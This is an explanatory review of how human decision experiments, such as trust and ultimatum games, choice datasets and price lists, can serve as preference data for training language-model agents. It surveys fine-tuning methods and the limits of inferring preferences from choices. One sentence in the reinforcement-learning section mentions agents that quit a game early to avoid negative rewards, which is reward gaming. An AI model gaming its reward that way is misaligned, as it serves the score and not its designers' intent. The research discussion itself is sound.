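# Using human decision-making experiments as preference data for aligning language-model agents

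## What choice experiments offer and how agents are trained

Preference alignment means further training a language model on evidence about what people prefer, usually a large set of human judgments comparing pairs of chatbot answers. A smaller line of work uses choice experiments, controlled studies in which economists and psychologists have people choose between options whose payoffs or features the researcher has set. This work is aimed mainly at language-model agents, which take actions with consequences, such as setting a price or making an offer, rather than only answering questions.

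### A choice and a comparison

*Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment at Tilburg University that included the following decision. Two anonymous people form a pair. The first can either leave both with 30 points or invest. If she invests, the second can give back, so that each gets 50 points, or keep, so that he gets 80 and she gets 20. A point is worth 17 eurocents, so giving back costs him €5.10. Of the 136 subjects, 27% chose to give back.

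*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, describes an ordinary annotation task. An annotator reads a conversation with a chatbot and two candidate replies from different models, rates the pair from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and justifies the rating in 10 to 50 words. Three to five people rate each pair. The resulting label is one rounded average, such as 2, for two replies of about 1,700 characters each.

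Both records include the rejected option, but in the Tilburg record its payoffs are known because the experimenter set them. Two chatbot replies differ in accuracy, tone, length and layout all at once, and the score does not show which difference decided the choice. The deciding difference may be trivial. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries. In a model fitted to 291 clear preferences, the two features with the most weight were the number of headings and the relative length.

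The Tilburg subjects also had money at stake. The researchers drew one of the 18 games at random and paid each subject according to the choices made in it. They also paid subjects for how accurately they had guessed what others would do in a further game. Subjects earned €18.80 on average for about an hour. Participants in the ChatGPT study earned $14 an hour regardless of which answers they preferred. The laboratory stakes are real but easy to overstate, because with 18 games and two roles, the expected cost of giving back in the game above is at most about 14 cents.

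Theory can also predict laboratory choices before anyone makes them. A person who cares only about his own payoff always keeps. Van Leeuwen and Alger also work out the choices of *homo moralis*, an agent that weighs its own payoff against the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. With a modest moral weight, this agent keeps when giving back would yield 50 or 60 points each, and gives back at 70. In the experiment, 27% of subjects gave back at 50 points, 35% at 60 and 51% at 70. Nobody has a comparable theory to predict which of two explanations of a Python script an annotator will prefer.

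Annotation covers a wider range of tasks than choice experiments do. The 40,476 samples that Wang and colleagues collected include science questions, 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages besides English, while a trust game covers one kind of situation.

### How an agent acts, and how training uses data

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it becomes an agent when a program treats its output as a move. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu describe a pricing simulation in which two models each post a price, receive the resulting quantities and profits as text, and post again. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the Tilburg games by filling in a fixed template of at most 20 characters, and discarded the 3.2% of replies that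 broke the format.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to turn input into output. Current methods differ in what information they need from a record.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a prompt and one answer to imitate. The training program compares the model's prediction with that answer and adjusts the weights to make the answer more probable. One example from Lu and colleagues contains an instruction to maximize expected payoff, a description of a game, and a worked solution. In the solution, a player who moves first can expect 47.16 points from cooperating and 43.72 from defecting. A player who moves second does better by defecting, whether the first player cooperated or defected. The solution ends with a short code for these three moves. Lu and colleagues wrote 400 such examples for each type of agent. The rejected option does not affect the training unless the text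 mentions it.

In reinforcement learning, a system produces some behaviour, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earned more. Somebody has to write the formula for the reward, and it can reward behaviour that its writer did not intend. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the survey traces to 2011 work on learning from comparisons, replaces the hand-written formula with a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to give each output a score. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one, and a wider gap means a more confident prediction that a person would choose the higher-scoring answer. The language model is then trained to produce outputs that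 score higher.

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, splitting the work in this way lets the reward model score behaviour that no human has labelled, and lets researchers test the reward model separately. Some reward models do poorly in such tests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a ready-made reward model with access to the user's stored memories picked the preferred answer in 52.9% of clear cases, below the 55.0% it would have scored by always picking the answer written without those memories. The study's own model reached 72.8% on people whose judgments were not used in its training.

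Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. Each training item contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while a comparison with the starting model limits how far the trained model departs from it.

The trust decision fits all of these. For supervised fine-tuning, the description of the game is the prompt and "give back" is the answer. For a reward model or for DPO, "give back" is the preferred answer and "keep" the rejected one. The labels are reversed for the 73% of subjects who chose "keep". The standard methods don't use the €5.10 in their calculations, and payoffs appear only as text in the prompt. A choice that cost someone five euros therefore counts as much as one that cost five cents, unless the researcher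 changes the training objective or varies the payoffs enough for the model to learn the pattern.

### The games

Most of what follows describes payoffs with four letters taken from the prisoner's dilemma, always ranked T > R > P > S. T (temptation) goes to a player who defects on a cooperator, R (reward) to each of two cooperators, P (punishment) to each of two defectors, and S (the sucker's payoff) to a player who cooperates while the other defects. Van Leeuwen and Alger use the same letters for the trust and ultimatum games, where they indicate little more than the order of the payoffs.

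The table gives one set of payoffs per game. The top three are in points and come from the Tilburg experiment. The dictator game and the gamble come from older human experiments that Horton, Filippas and Manning repeated with language models in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023).

| Game | Who decides what | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential prisoner's dilemma (T=80, R=75, P=30, S=20) | The first mover cooperates or defects. The second mover sees this, then cooperates or defects. | Both cooperate: 75 each. Both defect: 30 each. One defects alone: 80 for the defector, 20 for the cooperator. |
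| Trust game (T=80, R=50, P=30, S=20) | The first mover invests or does not. After an investment, the second mover gives back or keeps. | No investment: 30 each. Give back: 50 each. Keep: 20 for the investor, 80 for the keeper. |
| Ultimatum game (T=80, R=50, P=20, S=10) | The first mover proposes an equal or an unequal split. The second mover accepts or refuses an unequal one. | Equal: 50 each. Unequal and accepted: 80 for the proposer, 20 for the responder. Refused: 10 each. |
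| Dictator game | One person picks an allocation. The other has no say. | 600 for the decider and 400 for the other, or 300 and 700. |
| Gamble or sure sum | One person takes a sure amount or the contents of one box drawn from 100. | Ten boxes hold $25 and ninety hold nothing. |

In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested second mover always defects, because defecting earns 80 points rather than 75 after the first mover cooperates, and 30 rather than 20 after the first mover defects. The first mover's best choice depends on how second movers respond. At these payoffs, half the Tilburg subjects answered cooperation with cooperation and 4% answered defection with cooperation, so first movers earned 47.5 points on average by cooperating and 32 by defecting. A selfish first mover therefore does better by cooperating, and a researcher who sees only the opening move cannot tell a selfish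 player from a kind one. For this reason, Van Leeuwen and Alger asked every subject to choose at every decision point, in both roles, and to guess what others would do.

Refusal is the telling move in the ultimatum game. It costs the responder 10 points and the proposer 70, and 12% of subjects refused.

The dictator game is the simplest to analyse because the decider doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. Still, a single set of payoffs proves little about the decider's motives. In the example, both allocations total 1,000, and the first would appeal both to a selfish decider and to one who wants a small gap between the two people. Other payoffs separate these motives, but van Leeuwen and Alger show that no dictator game can separate a concern for the other person's payoff from the *homo moralis* concern with what would happen if everyone acted alike. Separating those two concerns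 requires a game in which both people move.

The gamble in the table is worth $2.50 on average. A person's certainty equivalent is the sure amount of cash they would find as appealing as drawing a box. When the chance of a gain is small, people tend to set this amount above the gamble's average value, as prospect theory (an account of risky choice) predicts. In an experiment that Horton and colleagues recount, Oprea removed the risk by opening all hundred boxes and paying the average, and people's valuations deviated in the same pattern. Oprea attributes the pattern to the difficulty of the calculation. Banki and colleagues reply that subjects misread the instructions and thought they still faced a lottery.

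### What a choice reveals

A utility function is a formula that scores outcomes so that preferred outcomes score higher. For a purely selfish player, the score is his own points. For others, the formula might subtract something when the two players' points are far apart. Economists infer people's formulas from their choices instead of asking for them, and call what they infer revealed preference. A subject who gives back in the trust game reveals that 50 points each scores higher for him than 80 for himself and 20 for the investor. That rules out the selfish formula, at least for this choice. Many other formulas still fit, and each further choice at different payoffs rules out more of them.

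An experiment's design determines which explanations of a choice it can rule out. Suppose an investor is sure that her partner will keep whatever she sends. Let R be the payoff when she invests and her partner gives back. If she cares only about the final distribution of points, R should not affect her decision, because she believes nobody will receive it. But if she asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does, and she would give back herself, raising R from 50 to 70 can lead her to invest. Van Leeuwen and Alger built their experiment around this contrast.

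Chen and colleagues apply a narrow version of the revealed-preference question to models. They ask which action a model chooses under given incentives, and whether it chooses the same one when the description changes but the payoffs do not. The answers describe the model's behaviour without requiring that it want anything.

People are inconsistent too. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the pattern matches what models of noisy choice assume, which is that people usually choose the better option and depart from it more often when the options are close. If a model didn't allow for such departures,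 a single careless choice would rule out every utility function. The logit choice rule, whose formula is given with the estimation methods, allows for them by assigning them a probability.

### From simulated subjects to trained agents

Economists first used language models in these games as stand-ins for people. In 2023 Horton argued that a model trained on human writing about buying, bargaining and fairness is an implicit model of humans, a *homo silicus*, which researchers can experiment on at almost no cost before recruiting anyone. The results since then are mixed. In the dictator games, models without further instructions chose quite differently from the original subjects, even though the published experiment was almost certainly in their training data. Horton and colleagues then instructed some simulated players to be selfish, some to be fair and some to be efficient, in proportions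 fitted to human choices in those games. In a set of two-stage games not used in the fitting, this mixture roughly halved the prediction error, from 0.182 to 0.094.

Differences between model and human behavior are a problem for researchers who want inexpensive substitutes for human subjects, but they are useful information for anyone who wants to deploy the model as an agent. Lu and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in 97% of sequential prisoner's dilemmas, against 30% for the Tilburg subjects, and hardly reacted to changes in the payoffs. They report that the human figure is based on 112 people, but the original table covers all 136. They argue that training on annotators' feedback was developed around single-user assistants and may not encode payoffs or the likely moves of other parties. GPT-4o's behavior is consistent with this argument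 but doesn't establish the cause. Two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same games, except that they accepted unequal offers.

Researchers then began using these experiments to train models. Chen and colleagues propose to "use these games twice", once to measure a model's preferences and again to generate examples that train it towards a chosen utility function. A formula produces these examples, so they are not records of human choices. The human experiment supplies the game, the assumptions about how opponents behave, and the standard for comparison. Other researchers train on the human choices themselves. The best-known case is Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on data from large numbers of psychological experiments. The two methods can produce very different agents from the same experiment, since most participants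 did not behave as any single formula prescribes.

Chen and colleagues list their stages as selecting games, measuring the model, generating examples, training, validating and certifying. Work that starts from human records has more to do before the training:

1. Decide what the agent should take from human choices, and whose choices they should be.
2. Find existing records or run a new experiment. The journal version of the Tilburg study, *Estimating social preferences and Kantian morality in strategic interactions* (2024), has public replication data.
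3. Check that the recorded answers express preferences, and not confusion or the wording of the question.
4. Estimate a utility function from the choices, for the people and for the untrained model.
5. Train the model on the recorded choices, on choices computed from the utility function, or with a reward model or training objective that builds in what experiments have found about human choice.
6. Test the agent in held-out settings, tasks whose structure differs from anything in the training data, and compare its behaviour there with human judgement.

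## Deciding what the agent should take from human choices

Among the Tilburg subjects, 27% gave money back after an investment in the trust game with payoffs of 80, 50, 30 and 20. A developer who wants to train an agent on this result must first decide what the agent should learn from it. The agent could copy what people do, errors included. It could serve what people want, even where errors lead them to choose something else. Or the developer could treat the experiment only as a source of formal preference models, openly choose one, and train the agent to follow it.

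### Three targets in one trust game

An agent that copies people gives back 27% of the time in this game. GPT-4o without further training gave back in 86% of Lu and colleagues' runs, so copying would make it far less generous. Copying is attractive because the developer needs no theory of which choices are mistakes, and anyone can check the agent against people's later choices.

Choices also convey trade-offs that people find hard to put into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had US adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. For each of the 267 people in the analysis, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the 13 choices and another received the written instructions. Both predicted what that person would choose in 13 new pairs. The agent given the choices was right 74% of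 the time, the agent given the instructions 71%, and an agent given no information about the person 65%. An agent given only two past choices did as well as the one given the instructions, if those choices came from pairs without an obvious answer. The gaps are small, but subjects wrote their instructions under good conditions. They could see their earlier choices, had to spend at least a minute writing, and knew that their bonus might depend on the agent.

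The 27% figure is a share of people, each of whom answered once at these payoffs, so it doesn't show how often any one person would give back. An agent that gives back at random in 27% of games would match the group's average but quite possibly not the behavior of anyone in the group.

The case for correcting people's choices starts with choices they regret. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still miss what they value. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply the same distinction between behaviour and values to chatbot training. They assume that annotators have true preferences that cognitive bias sometimes hides, and give less weight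 to comparisons where bias seems likely.

In the trust game, correction means asking what the second movers, or trustees, would endorse on reflection, which the data do not show. Once the first player has invested, the two players' points total 100 whatever the trustee does, so giving some back only makes the split more even. On reflection, a trustee who kept 80 might stand by his decision, since it wasted nothing and the roles could have been reversed, or he might decide that he had let down someone who trusted him. The corrected rate of giving back could therefore be anywhere from zero to 100%.

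An agent that follows a formula gives back always or never, depending on the formula. *Homo economicus* and *homo moralis* both keep at these payoffs, though for *homo moralis* the reason is less obvious. If everyone invested and gave back, a player would get 50 points in either role. If everyone invested and kept, the same player would get 80 as second mover and 20 as first mover, which also averages 50. The moral part of the formula therefore favours neither move, and self-interest decides. An agent that always gives back needs something else in its formula, such as a penalty β for being ahead:

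score = own points − β × (own points − other player's points)

Giving back scores 50 and keeping scores 80 − 60β, so this agent gives back whenever β is above 0.5.

The argument for choosing a formula is that an agent will have some preferences regardless, and a formula lets other people see what they are. A formula also specifies what the agent should do at payoffs that no experiment has covered. In *Examining LLMs in Economic Settings*, Ross (2024) applied experimental designs from human studies to language models. The models were generally more averse to inequality and losses than human subjects, less averse to risk, and more inclined to prefer early rewards. Most struggled to behave consistently across settings. Ross proposes "economic alignment", a form of AI alignment concerned with which human preferences we would like to build into a model's decisions. Lu and colleagues offer one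 way to choose those preferences. They treat alignment as a design problem to solve before deployment, and contrast this with Centaur, which imitates recorded human behaviour.

Still, a developer who chooses openly may not get the agent she expects. She might pick the "moral" formula hoping for an agent that repays trust, but at these payoffs that formula prescribes keeping the money. Training also introduces errors. Both formulas prescribe never giving money back in this game, but after Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the agents, the self-interested one gave money back in 40% of runs and the moral one in 30%. The moral agent's rate is close to the human rate by accident, since its formula prescribes zero.

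### Why choices alone do not reveal errors

A developer who wants to correct people's errors has to know which choices are errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone is not enough to identify them. The paper models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, neither of which an observer can see. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

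Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can be defined to produce that behaviour regardless of the reward function. For example, if a trustee always keeps the money, every reward function fits his choices perfectly when paired with a planner that always keeps the money.

| How he decides | Value of keeping | Value of giving back | What he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher value | 1 | 0 | To keep |
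| Takes the action with the lower value | −1 | 0 | To give back |
| Keeps, whatever the values | 0 | 0 | Neither |

To serve him well, an agent would have to keep if the top row were true and give back if the middle row were true, but his behavior cannot show which row is true. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. Whatever policy an agent adopts without this knowledge, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

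Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A program for any row of the table needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so these explanations are among the simplest. Simplicity also fails to distinguish a preference from its opposite. If we take a sensible account of a person, flip the sign of the reward function, and make the planner flip it back, the new account is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour, but in it the person wants the reverse.

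Both results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, citing how much detail human bias involves. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to include how much the digits had biased them.

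Correction may still be possible, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as "no reason for despair". People routinely judge one another to be irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, about which preferences are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Once a developer supplies such assumptions, the rest may follow from data. But supplying them is a value judgment, like choosing a utility function, and outsiders will find it harder to spot.

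The logit choice rule assumes that people depart from the better option at random. This works for slips of attention, but if someone gives in to the same temptation every day, a developer who relies on the rule will record the temptation as a preference.

### Assumptions that help, and what they cost

Evans and colleagues replaced random error with two specific failings, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. In their model, a person multiplies the value of a reward that is *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where a larger *k* means more impatience. Such a person may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, he changes his mind and takes the $100. The model allows for people who foresee these changes of mind and plan around them, and for people who don't.

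Evans and colleagues' test case is a small map with a vegetarian cafe and a chain of donut shops. A character eats donuts on two trips out of three, and on the other he takes a long route to the cafe that avoids walking past a donut shop. A model that includes temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the cafe, while a model without it favours donuts and treats the detour as noise. When 50 people were shown the same trips, 54% of them thought he preferred the cafe.

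A different assumption about people's errors can therefore reverse a conclusion about their preferences. The new conclusion is harder to verify, because the human judgments had a margin of error of 7 points either way, a range that includes an even split, and because the character is fictional and has no real preference to check the answer against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than onlookers' inferences as a priority.

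*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies similar reasoning to online platforms. It opens with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. His host cannot tell whether he wants more chips or wishes somebody would move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could simply refill it.

In their model, a user has a deliberate self and an impulsive one. The deliberate self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user then moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. On these rules, an average visit contains 1/(1 − *q*) items that the deliberate self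 wants and *p*/(1 − *p*) that it does not. The visit is worth

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is one half. At *p* = 0.5, the user views three items on average and the visit is worth 1. If the platform switches to more tempting content and *p* rises to 0.6, the user views 3.5 items but the visit is worth 0.5. Once *p* passes two-thirds, its value is negative, and a user who foresees this stops coming. A platform that tracks only session length would see steady improvement until the user quit. Session length can also rise because *q* has risen, which makes the user better off. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even small amounts of additional data can help a platform distinguish these cases.

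They explicitly count the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. This is easy to accept for potato chips, but harder for a trustee who gives money back on impulse and would have kept it if he had stopped to calculate. He may approve of the impulse more than the calculation.

Risky choice raises the same difficulty. One of Ellis and Huang's questions offered a sure prize or an 80% chance of a larger one. A related question divided both chances by four, offering a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, requires the same preference in both questions. Three-quarters of subjects broke this rule, or a closely related one, at least once in four opportunities, although careless answers may account for some of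 these cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice was rational in such problems, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. A developer who trains an agent to avoid such reversals takes a side in that disagreement.

Horter and colleagues face less of this difficulty because the questions they use to test their method, unlike the trustee's decision, have an answer they can treat as unbiased. In one well-known problem, people read about Linda, a politically active woman. Most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which can't be right because anyone who is both is also a bank teller.

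### What people want from an agent acting for them

A developer could also ask people whether they want an agent to choose as they do. The evidence on this is mostly indirect.

Ellis and Huang come closest to testing what people want an agent to take from their choices about risk. Subjects picked which of two agents would decide for them, one given their past choices and the other given their written instructions, and the agent's decision could affect their bonus. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that matched them better, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Subjects did try to choose well, since 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. These results don't show that subjects wanted an agent to copy them. Ellis and Huang measure success by agreement with a subject's own later choices, so an agent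 that avoided the subject's mistakes would count as a failure.

The two agents made conflicting predictions on about a quarter of the questions. When Ellis and Huang gave a single agent both the written instructions and the past choices, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of the conflicts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. They suggest that the two companies' training methods explain the gap, though they did not test this. A developer who supplies both should therefore expect the choice of model to affect how often the agent follows the instructions when the two conflict.

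People may also believe that an agent already agrees with them when it doesn't. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), subjects had incentives to predict the choices of generative AI. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the AI's, and individuals' predictions tracked their own choices. Someone with such beliefs can end up worse off delegating to the AI than not using it. A user's willingness to delegate is therefore poor evidence that she approves of the agent's preferences.

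Experiments on fairness suggest that people may want a delegate to behave differently from themselves. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes work in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when they played through a programmed agent. In another game it describes, a group risks a loss unless it reaches a shared goal. Groups succeeded significantly more often when participants selected or programmed an agent, yet most participants said afterwards that they would prefer to play themselves, perhaps because individual earnings were so unequal. Other studies in the review found that people were more selfish and cheated more when they delegated. Whether delegation makes people behave better or worse is unsettled, but if it changes their choices in either direction, the developer has to decide whether to copy the moves people make themselves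 or the moves they would program.

Many people would rather not hand over the decision. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants said which form of AI help they would use if they played again. An advisor was chosen by 107 people, while 47 (19.3%) chose a delegate. People who wanted no AI help cited trust and control, while those who wanted a delegate liked how easy it was.

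*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults with experience of AI, reports similar wishes outside the laboratory. Each participant judged nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. They favoured automation more where they expected to save money and less where they feared losing personal fulfilment. In written answers, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a human kept oversight or the final say. However, the agents were hypothetical, and wanting the final say doesn't show whether a person wants an agent to copy her choices or correct them.

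Horter and colleagues cite research showing that people, in some circumstances, prefer a machine to follow the intent behind their words rather than the literal wording. That supports letting the agent interpret instructions to some extent, but it does not show that people want help with the intent itself. A more direct test would give each subject two agents, one that repeats her pattern of choices and one that removes the reversals from it. The researcher would show her where the agents differ and pay her according to the one she picks.

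### Which target suits which use

Agents built to simulate people should copy human choices, including the mistakes. An economist who pilots an experiment on simulated subjects, for example, needs to know what real subjects will do. The agents should also match the variety among people as well as the average. Suppose 27 of 100 simulated trustees always give money back and the rest never do. In a single round, they give the same average result as 100 trustees who each give money back at random 27% of the time. Over many rounds the results diverge, because investors can learn which partners to trust only in the first group.

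For an agent that acts for one user, her own choices are a good starting point, since even a few are informative and people write poor instructions. Correction is easiest to defend where she would immediately agree that she had made an error, such as misreading the terms or picking an option that is worse in every respect. Those cases may be rare. On Ellis and Huang's easiest questions, the agent given past choices matched subjects 99% of the time, which leaves little room for obvious errors. Where the error is disputable, the agent can point out the inconsistency and let her decide. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which concerns AI systems with a duty to act in someone's interest, similarly proposes that such a system might usefully act as an advisor, correcting a person's inconsistencies over time.

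An agent that acts among other agents also affects people who never chose it. In the trust game, the trustee's decision changes the investor's payoff by 30 points, but the investor has no say in how the trustee's agent is trained. The case for an openly chosen formula is strongest here, because the other parties can read it, object to it and test the agent against it. Testing matters as much as the formula, since the agents of Lu and colleagues strayed far from theirs. Users may also be reluctant to buy an agent that is fair at its owner's expense. Lu and colleagues recount earlier research in which people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to buy cars that would protect their passengers.

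## Finding or collecting the choices

Whatever an agent is meant to learn from people, its developer needs records of what they chose and what else they could have chosen. Other researchers may already have published some. The large collections are free to download, but researchers built them mostly to study or predict human behaviour, and many of the tasks are very different from the decisions an agent will have to make.

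### Existing experiments

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments, or about 178 choices per person. The researchers selected experiments that had public trial-by-trial data and could be described in words without losing much information. In typical tasks, people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, or learn which shapes belong to which category. The experiments came from separate studies, so they had no common incentive scheme.

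Psych-101 mostly records people acting alone, which is its biggest gap for a developer whose agent will bargain. Binz and colleagues list economic games among the domains they still have to add. They also acknowledge a strong bias towards Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations and a neglect of individual differences such as age and personality.

The successor, Psych-201, fills some of these gaps. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) invited researchers on social media to contribute transcripts. The resulting dataset has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, along with details such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers. Seven of the added studies are economic games. One covers matrix games, in which each player picks a row or column of a payoff table. Oh and Gobet (2026) report in *Small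 Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that it contains 90,000 decisions in 2,400 games. The contributions received only a light review for formatting errors and bugs, which would not catch a badly designed experiment.

Some of the behavioural effects in Psych-201 are also fragile. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) used the 137 experiments in which people answer by pressing a button, with 7.0 million choices in the training set. The paper's model narrowly missed several published effects. When Binz and Schulz redrew samples of the original size from the human participants, some of these effects reappeared only 65–85% of the time.

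The largest set of gambles is choices13k. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, collected 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles. Participants received $0.75 plus 10% of their winnings from one randomly drawn problem. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, reports a slightly different count of 14,568 problems, with 14,711 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the sample problem from *SimBench*, machine A has a 5% chance of losing $1 and otherwise pays $26, while machine B has a 95% chance of paying $21 and otherwise pays $23.

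The instructions, as *SimBench* reproduces them, limit what we can learn from these choices. They tell workers to maximize the dollars they receive, so a worker who picks the safer machine may have miscalculated rather than preferred safety. They also set the bonus to zero whenever the result is negative, so nobody could lose money and the data cannot show how people behave when they can. And because fewer than 20 people answered each problem, the measured share choosing machine A is typically off by about 12 percentage points when opinion is evenly split.

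*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SocSci210, a dataset built from 210 experiments on nationally representative US samples. It contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people and their demographic details. In one experiment, participants read a headline about how few young Americans have savings, then rated their worry about the economy from 1 to 7. The researchers varied what participants read and compared the ratings.

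Most of these answers are ratings of attitudes, and a participant gains nothing by answering 5 instead of 4. A rating also lacks the rejected option that DPO needs, so Kolluri and colleagues used a different answer that someone else had given to the same question. Training on these pairs teaches a model to distinguish between people, which is useful for simulation, but the pairs don't show what anyone would give up to get something else.

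A still newer corpus includes simulated answers. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, drew on many sources, including 78 social-science experiments, to train a model called Chiron. Participant-level data from such experiments are rarely public, so the researchers generated virtual respondents whose answers match the published means, standard deviations and treatment effects. Different sets of answers can produce the same statistics. On a seven-point scale, for example, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2 whether half of a group answers 2 and half answers 6, or equal numbers of people give each answer from 1 to 7. A developer who wants to know whether people are polarized therefore needs the original records.

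The Tilburg data on trust, ultimatum and prisoner's dilemma games are tiny by comparison, but they are best suited to training agents because they record both the moves players made for real money and their beliefs about others. The sample has only 136 people, or 112 in Lu and colleagues' comparison, so the 27% who gave money back could differ by 7 or 8 percentage points from the share among similar people. All the subjects came to one laboratory in the Netherlands, and each answered only once for any given set of payoffs.

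*BehaviorBench* (2026) draws on a larger record of games, using 12,685 observations from 6,279 players on MobLab, an online platform for economic games with tens of thousands of players from more than 50 countries. The Econographics dataset has 21 behavioural measures, including altruism, trust and risk aversion, from a survey that offered 1,000 Americans monetary incentives. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, gave these traits to simulated players of the ultimatum game. They compared the results with an experiment on different people, so they could check the simulated population but not whether any one person's traits predicted that person's offers. They recommend collecting traits and offers from the same participants.

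### Asking about moves that may never happen

A developer building an agent to book travel or negotiate refunds, for example, will probably not find her situation in any of these collections. If she runs her own experiment, she has to decide how to ask participants for their choices.

In a game with successive moves, ordinary play shows how each second mover responds to only one first move. On average, 30% of Tilburg subjects opened the sequential prisoner's dilemma by cooperating, so 68 pairs playing normally would produce only about 20 responses to cooperation. With the strategy method, the researcher asks everyone what they would do at every decision point, then matches people into pairs and carries out the answers that apply. All 136 subjects then respond to both cooperation and defection, and they have a reason to answer seriously because any answer may be carried out.

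The method also lets a researcher put the same questions to a model. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o went through the 18 games in fifty sessions, giving its moves and beliefs in both roles. The method's main weakness is that people may plan more calmly than they act. Someone who would have promised in advance to accept an insulting offer may refuse it when she receives it. If the agent will respond to live opponents, it is worth having some participants play in real time to see whether the answers differ.

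### A price list worked through

Certainty equivalents need a different kind of question. Take the gamble from the first section, a draw from 100 boxes of which ten hold $25 and the rest nothing. The researcher could simply ask for the sure amount that seems equally good, but people find that hard, and someone who expects to sell the gamble has a reason to exaggerate. A price list breaks the question into easy choices. In each row, an imaginary participant picks either the gamble or a sure sum:

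| Sure sum | Her choice |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | Gamble |
| $1.50 | Gamble |
| $2.00 | Gamble |
| $2.50 | Gamble |
| $3.00 | Gamble |
| $3.50 | Sure sum |
| $4.00 | Sure sum |
| $4.50 | Sure sum |

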